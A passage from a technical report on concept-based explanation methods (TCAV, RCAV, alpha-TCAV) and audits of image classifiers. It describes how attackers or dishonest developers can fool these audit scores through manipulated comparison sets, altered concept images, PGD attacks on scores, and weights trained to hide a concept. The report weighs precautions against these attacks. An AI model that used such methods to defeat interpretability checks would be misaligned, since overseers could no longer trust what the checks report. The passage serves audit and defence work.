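The untargeted attack in the worked example leaves a very short CAV whose direction depends on where the attack stops. The table compares the hard count with the soft vote at three stopping points, using $\alpha = 1$ for simplicity.

| Striped mean | Hard count | Soft vote |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), no attack | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| (1.1, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| (0.9, 1.2) | 0.4 | 0.48 |
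| (1.1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.52 |

After the attack, the hard count is arbitrary, while the soft vote is always close to neutral. The soft vote describes the CAV more accurately, since the CAV now contains almost no information. However, it does not help an auditor who wants to know about stripes, because the concept stays hidden. Smoothing may even help the attacker by making the neutral result reliable.

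The recommended scaling changes the numbers but not the conclusion. With 40 striped pictures, 50 comparison pictures, activations with variance 1 and $\kappa = 1$, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.54 when the attack stops at (1.1, 0.8). With a hundred times as many pictures, all attacked in the same way, the score would be 0.60, the same as the hard count, because the extra data would reduce the estimated uncertainty without correcting the direction.

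Smoothing does little to stop a targeted attack. The attack that imitates stripes raises the soft vote for corgis from 0.50, the value with the unmanipulated CAV, to 0.75, close to the 0.78 for real stripes. The hard count rises less, from 0.6 to 0.8, so smoothing makes the false effect look larger. Smoothing also doesn't correct for a manipulated comparison set. The set with mean (5, 1) reverses the CAV and lowers the soft vote for stripes from 0.78 to 0.22.

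RCAV rescales every CAV to the same length before taking the step, so a CAV that an attack has shrunk to almost nothing produces as large a step as an unattacked one. With a fixed $\alpha$, the step would be tiny, which is the only sign of trouble. Without that sign, RCAV depends on its significance test to show that the direction is meaningless.

### A significant result for the wrong concept

After an untargeted attack, the real CAV often scores no better than the shuffled ones, so the permutation test correctly reports no significant effect. This is the result the attacker wants, as it is with Kim and colleagues' test.

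A targeted attack, by contrast, can pass this test. Suppose an attacker has moved corgi pictures towards honeycombs, as Brown and Kvinge did. The altered pictures now differ consistently from the comparison pictures in a way that matters to the class "honeycomb". Shuffling the labels destroys this pattern just as it would destroy a genuine one, so the real CAV can easily score higher than the shuffled ones. The test can show that the two groups differ in something the network uses, but not whether the label "corgi" fits that difference.

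The same applies to a reversed comparison set, because the p-value depends on how far the score is from neutral, not on its sign. In the worked example, if the later layers are linear, a reversed CAV changes RCAV's class score for stripes from 0.3 to −0.3, which is equally far from zero. The incorrect conclusion that stripes count against "zebra" could therefore pass the test as easily as the correct one.

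RCAV's usual comparison set adds another risk, because its designers trained each CAV against the other concepts in a group, such as stripes against dots and zigzags, instead of against random pictures. An untargeted attack on stripes can then leave a CAV that points away from dots, as probably happened in Brown and Kvinge's experiments. Because that direction is meaningful, the attack could produce a wrong result that passes the test, although nobody has tried it.

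### A linear change that misleads both methods

A finite step measures something a gradient cannot only if the network responds non-linearly along the step. In the two-model example, every zebra image activates two units equally, and the developer adds $\lambda$ times their difference to the zebra logit. With $g$ as the original gradient and $n = (1, -1)$, a step of length $\eta$ changes the logit by

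$$\frac{\eta}{\|v\|}\,\big(g \cdot v + \lambda\, n \cdot v\big)$$

This is the altered sensitivity score multiplied by a positive constant. A longer step only multiplies the same wrong slope.

The table shows the result for a zebra image with activations (1, 1), a horse logit of 0, the CAV (2, 0) and a step of length 1. All three models give this image a 0.73 probability of being a zebra.

| λ | Sensitivity score | Change in zebra probability after the step | Soft vote, α = 1 |
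|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 2 | +0.15 | 0.98 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −2 | −2 | −0.23 | 0.02 |

With $\lambda = -1$, the soft vote is easier to interpret than the hard count, which would treat the zero as evidence against the concept. But the soft vote still hides the reliance on stripes. With $\lambda = -2$, stripes appear to count against "zebra" under both methods.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, proved that the TCAV score is always 0 or 1 at a layer followed only by a linear map. They propose using the last hidden layer as a substitute for the few layers before it, because scores at these layers usually agree well. This saves a lot of computation, but the score then depends on the sign of a single number. An attacker who rotates the CAV far enough to flip that sign changes the score from 1 to 0.

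RCAV's test fails at such a layer in a two-class model. Any CAV that changes the logits shifts the prediction for every image in the same direction, so both real and shuffled CAVs score 0.5 or −0.5. The p-value is therefore 1 for every concept, including those the network depends on. With more classes, the direction can vary between images because it depends on which other classes each image resembles.

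### Altered images and an easier target for gradient attacks

Where the network is curved, a score based on a finite step can resist small changes to the explained images. In the worked example, an attacker moved the fourth zebra image's activations slightly and changed its sensitivity from 0.6 to −0.04. With the second derivatives assumed there, a step of length 1 along the CAV would still raise the zebra logit by 0.48, compared with 0.8 before the attack. The attacker would have to move the activations by at least 0.36 to reverse the effect of that step, while 0.13 is enough to change the sign of the gradient-based score.

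This protection depends on how the logit curves along the CAV. If it curved downwards by the same amount, the step would lower the logit by 0.2 even on an unmodified image.

RCAV is also easier to attack in one respect. Its image score is the difference between two model outputs, so PGD needs only first derivatives, not the second derivatives that a gradient-based score requires. An attacker could use PGD to find an image that keeps its predicted class but has the desired RCAV score. The size of the perturbation needed is unknown.

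α-TCAV has a similar weakness, because PGD can optimise a soft vote directly. The attacker gains little from this, since a smooth curve can stand in for the hard count of ordinary TCAV, as in the 2025 attack by Schnoor and colleagues.

He and colleagues' experiment on GCAV used a single concept and class, and would be easy to repeat for both methods. Token pushing does not use the score, so a first test could reuse an existing set of altered images. An adaptive attack on RCAV would also have to include the permutation test in its objective, since an attacker who wants to promote a concept needs a score that is both high and statistically significant.

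## What a concept score can support in an audit

What an auditor can conclude from a concept score depends on who supplied the model, the two sets of examples and the explained images.

### Who controls the inputs

| Input | Developer examines its own model | Outside auditor with the weights | Outside auditor with only a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Concept examples | Developer, often from a shared set | Auditor | Developer |
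| Non-concept examples | Developer | Auditor | Developer |
| Explained images | Developer | Auditor, if suitable images are available | Developer |

A developer that examines its own model usually wants the right answer, so the main danger is tampering by others. An intruder may have altered the developer's pictures or a shared concept set, or a supplier may have manipulated a pretrained network that the developer built on. The developer can deal with altered files by taking new photographs or comparing the files with a trusted copy. But a product team that needs a clean result before a launch can pick a convenient comparison set without altering anything, so someone outside the team should choose that set before anyone computes a score.

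An outside auditor with the weights can recompute the scores using pictures the developer has never seen. This rules out token pushing by the developer and any developer influence over the comparison set. The developer could still have manipulated the model itself, having trained the weights. Training code and records would help the auditor detect this, because fine-tuning against an explanation needs an extra penalty term that accurate records would show.

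TCAV uses activations and gradients, so an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot compute it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) set out which tests each level of access allows. Gradient-based tests need either full access or "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one, trusting the developer to connect the right model. Auditors have more control if they work in a secure room at the developer's offices, which still keeps the weights on site.

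According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers can often only query a deployed system, while internal teams may have full access to it.

An auditor who receives only the developer's report cannot rule out any of the four attacks, and the developer may not need an attack to make a real shortcut look harmless. A developer that tries five layers, three kinds of CAV and four comparison sets gets 60 scores. If each score independently had a one-in-twenty chance of making the shortcut look harmless, at least one would do so 95 per cent of the time. Scores from the same model are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer needs only one misleading score to report. The auditor can ask for all 60 scores and a plan dated before the tests, but cannot check that any of the numbers are real without access to the model.

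### Precautions and their gaps

| Precaution | What it prevents or detects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own concept pictures | Token pushing by the developer | Model manipulation |
| File hashes | Changes made after someone recorded the hash | Earlier tampering, and selective use of genuine files |
| Comparison set fixed in advance | Picking the set with the most convenient score | A poor choice made in good faith |
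| Several layers and CAV methods | Hiding a concept from one layer or one kind of classifier | Token pushing, which can affect many layers |
| Shuffled-label controls | Scores that a meaningless CAV could match | Targeted attacks and hidden concepts |
| Matching the audited weights to the deployed ones | Submitting a different model for the audit | Manipulation of the deployed model itself |

A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The hash identifies the file but gives no evidence that the file was sound when it was hashed. Shuffled-label controls, the basis of RCAV's permutation test, can't rule out tampering either, because a targeted attack can pass them.

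The simplest way to check that the deployed model has the same weights as the audited one is to hash the weights file on the server that runs the product. If the auditor cannot access that server, the next best check is to send the same images to both models and compare the outputs. Ordinary images are a weak test, so the comparison should include images in which the concept appears where it normally would not.

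Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system, and recommend that findings lapse when their key assumptions no longer hold. A finding based on a concept score should lapse after any change to the model's weights, since even a small amount of fine-tuning can change the score.

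### A ruler in the photograph

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a skin-lesion classifier relies on rulers in the photographs. Doctors often use a ruler to show the size of a lesion they believe is cancerous. In a very rough count of a public collection, *Interpretations are useful* (2019) found some sort of measure in 13 per cent of cancerous images and 5 per cent of benign ones, and both networks in the study learned to use the difference. At those rates, seeing a ruler multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.6, which would raise a 10 per cent chance of cancer to 22 per cent.

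The same imbalance can spoil the CAV. In a collection with equal numbers of cancerous and benign lesions, those rates would make 72 per cent of the photographs with rulers cancerous, but only 48 per cent of those without. Suppose a ruler shifts the average activations by $r$ and cancer shifts them by $m$. The difference-of-means CAV for "ruler" is then

$$v = r + (0.72 - 0.48)\,m = r + 0.24\,m$$

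and an image with gradient $g$ has the sensitivity score

$$g \cdot v = g \cdot r + 0.24\, g \cdot m$$

In a competent classifier, $g \cdot m$ should usually be positive for the cancer output, so "ruler" could get a high score even if $g \cdot r$ were zero and rulers had no effect on the network's output. The auditor can remove the $g \cdot m$ term by using the same proportion of cancerous lesions in both sets. Other differences that go with rulers, such as the hospital or the camera, also need to be balanced across the sets.

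*Explaining Explainability* reports a real test of this kind on a ResNet-50 network fine-tuned to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. The researchers computed CAVs for "ruler" and two other suspected shortcuts, using 70 pictures per concept and 30 random comparison sets. The CAVs' classifiers were about 80 to 90 per cent accurate. After the researchers randomly flipped the example pictures to stop the CAVs from depending on where an object appeared in the frame, more layers gave significant scores. Rulers appeared to count towards melanoma at one layer and against it at a later layer. The two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than 1 per cent, which gave no reason to prefer either, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

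A high score would support only the claim that, at this layer, moving these images' activations along this CAV tends to raise the melanoma output. That is enough reason to investigate the model but not to withdraw it, because the CAV may represent something besides rulers. *Explaining Explainability* gives an example with artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes. The concept "red" scored high for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the class definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red. The concept scored high because its CAV had become similar to the CAV for "triangle".

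*ICON decomposition* reports high concept scores for an object that was absent from the model's training images. The researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope lens, then audited it on images in which the lens appeared more often with melanoma. Two kinds of CAV assigned the lens substantial importance. The paper's own method, ICON, measures how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the others. By that measure, the lens explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the last two layers.

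The experiment shows that the classifier could not have learned the lens as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the classifier would ignore a lens. A dark ring might still change the prediction because it resembles the edge of a lesion. A high CAV score could then correctly reflect the model's sensitivity, and only the inferred cause would be wrong.

**A low score** means only that this CAV, at this layer, showed no positive influence on these images, so it cannot rule out reliance on rulers. The developer may have manipulated the weights, or the network may represent rulers in a way that a single direction does not capture. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, a hidden message still lowered one network's accuracy after the message's score had become neutral. A TCAV score close to 0 may mean that rulers count against melanoma, which would also be a form of reliance and could lead the model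 to miss cancers.

**When layers conflict**, their scores don't show whether rulers count for or against melanoma. The conflict is also weak evidence of tampering, because layers often conflict when nobody has tampered with the scores. *Explaining Explainability* measures agreement on a scale from 0, when the layers are evenly split over the direction of the effect, to 1, when they all agree. The average for a selection of ImageNet concepts and classes was 0.868, but 14 per cent of the results were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. The auditor should report every layer separately, because an average, or a method such as GCAV that penalises disagreement, could turn the conflict into a neutral score that looks like a finding.

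Because of these problems, the paper advises all CAV users to compute CAVs at several layers, check whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and plot which parts of the image contribute to each CAV. In the melanoma study, the classifiers behind the medical concepts' CAVs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate with random comparison images. With images that lacked the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, but the similarity check showed that concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often became the most similar pairs. The researchers decided that neither set of scores was meaningful. The advice is meant for honest users, and an attacker who knows the checks could try to satisfy them.

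### Adding or removing the ruler

The auditor can also test the question directly by adding a ruler to a photograph and measuring how the prediction changes. If $p(x)$ is the predicted probability of melanoma for image $x$, and $x^{+}$ is the same image with a ruler, the average effect over $n$ images is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p(x_i^{+}) - p(x_i)\big]$$

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a classifier already on the market. They digitally added scale bars from six sources to images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the classifier correctly identified 94 of the moles. With four of the bars, it correctly identified between 0 and 47 and mistook the rest for melanomas. It recognised 20 of the melanomas without a bar and between 20 and 22 with one.

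TCAV for melanoma normally uses pictures of melanomas, but here the bars caused errors on pictures of moles. An auditor should therefore also compute the sensitivity of the melanoma output on pictures of moles.

Auditors can also test a classifier by removing an object from its images. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined the ink markings that surgeons draw on skin. After the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, the classifier correctly identified 97.2 per cent of benign lesions.

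These tests need no gradients and can run on the deployed system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least query access, because the answers reflect how the system would behave in practice. A direct test can also expose model manipulation that keeps TCAV from detecting the ruler but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

Casper and colleagues note that developers who know what a black-box test contains can change the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A dishonest developer who knew which six scale bars the auditor would use could train the model to ignore only those, so the auditor should keep the bars secret and vary them. Varying them also matters when the developer is honest, because two of the six bars caused no significant increase in false alarms, and an audit that used only those two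 might have cleared the classifier.

An edited picture may also change the network's output because it looks unusual. Adding a blank strip of the same size and contrast would show how much of the effect is specific to rulers. Cropping out a ruler also removes some of the surrounding skin, and painting over it may leave traces. A ruler can also be legitimately useful because it shows the lesion's size. To test whether the network uses it this way, the auditor could keep the ruler and change the spacing of its marks.

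A negative result also has limits. If a bar did not change the diagnosis of any of 107 moles, the true rate of changed diagnoses among similar moles could still be as high as about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Other rulers, cameras and lesions would need separate tests.

When the concept score is low but a well-controlled direct test finds an effect, the auditor should trust the direct test, because the prediction changed. When the score is high but the direct test finds nothing, the CAV may represent something else along with rulers, or the auditor may have tested the wrong rulers. Matched example sets and a wider range of rulers can help distinguish these explanations.

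Some concepts, such as a person's sex in a brain scan, are too hard to edit on their own. *ICON decomposition* suggested that a classifier meant to detect binge drinking from scans relied mainly on sex. The researchers checked this by retraining the model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Accuracy fell from 60.0 to 53.3 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This supports the finding, but retraining requires the data and tests a new model, not the deployed one. Concept scores are most useful when a concept is too hard to edit, and for screening a long list of concepts to decide which deserve a more demanding test.

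### Ordinary security, or a dishonest developer

One view is that tampering with concept files is an ordinary security problem. An intruder who can alter an auditor's pictures could probably alter the final report too. The defenses are access controls, hashes and a few dozen new photographs, which cost little and require no new theory of explanation.

The opposing view is that shared concept sets are a single point of failure, as Brown and Kvinge argue, and that the developer may be the adversary. Hashing the images does not protect against a developer who prepared them, and access controls do not keep developers out of their own systems.

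The disagreement over the concept files is smaller than it looks, since Brown and Kvinge also call for better security practices. An outside auditor who brings new pictures largely avoids the problem of tampered files. The first view is much weaker for the other routes, because security checks would pass both a biased comparison set and a manipulated model. The comparison set can consist entirely of genuine files, and the model can be exactly the one the developer deployed.

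Brundage and colleagues propose a four-level scale for audits of the most advanced AI companies that accounts for the possibility of a dishonest developer. Auditors rely more on what the company provides at the lower levels, and they can rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions only at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. A skin-lesion classifier is far smaller than the systems the scale is meant for, so an auditor could verify more of it. But an auditor who relied only on the developer's concept scores would still have to assume that the developer was honest.

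### What the rules ask for

Casper and colleagues reviewed rules and proposals that rely on audits or explanations. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and people in the European Union who are harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation. The principle most relevant to falsified scores comes from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report, which states that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. A manipulated TCAV score would violate that principle. As Casper and colleagues describe them, none of the requirements mentions concept scores or requires explanations to resist manipulation. The EU AI Act was still a draft when they wrote, so their review does not cover the final Act or its standards.

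An EU code of practice addresses how much access outside evaluators should get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels to clarify what the code means in practice by "appropriate" access: queries with minimal information, partial access with substantial information, and full access with comprehensive information. Full access would let an evaluator compute concept scores independently. But the proposal concerns dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, so it would not give an auditor the weights of a skin-lesion classifier.
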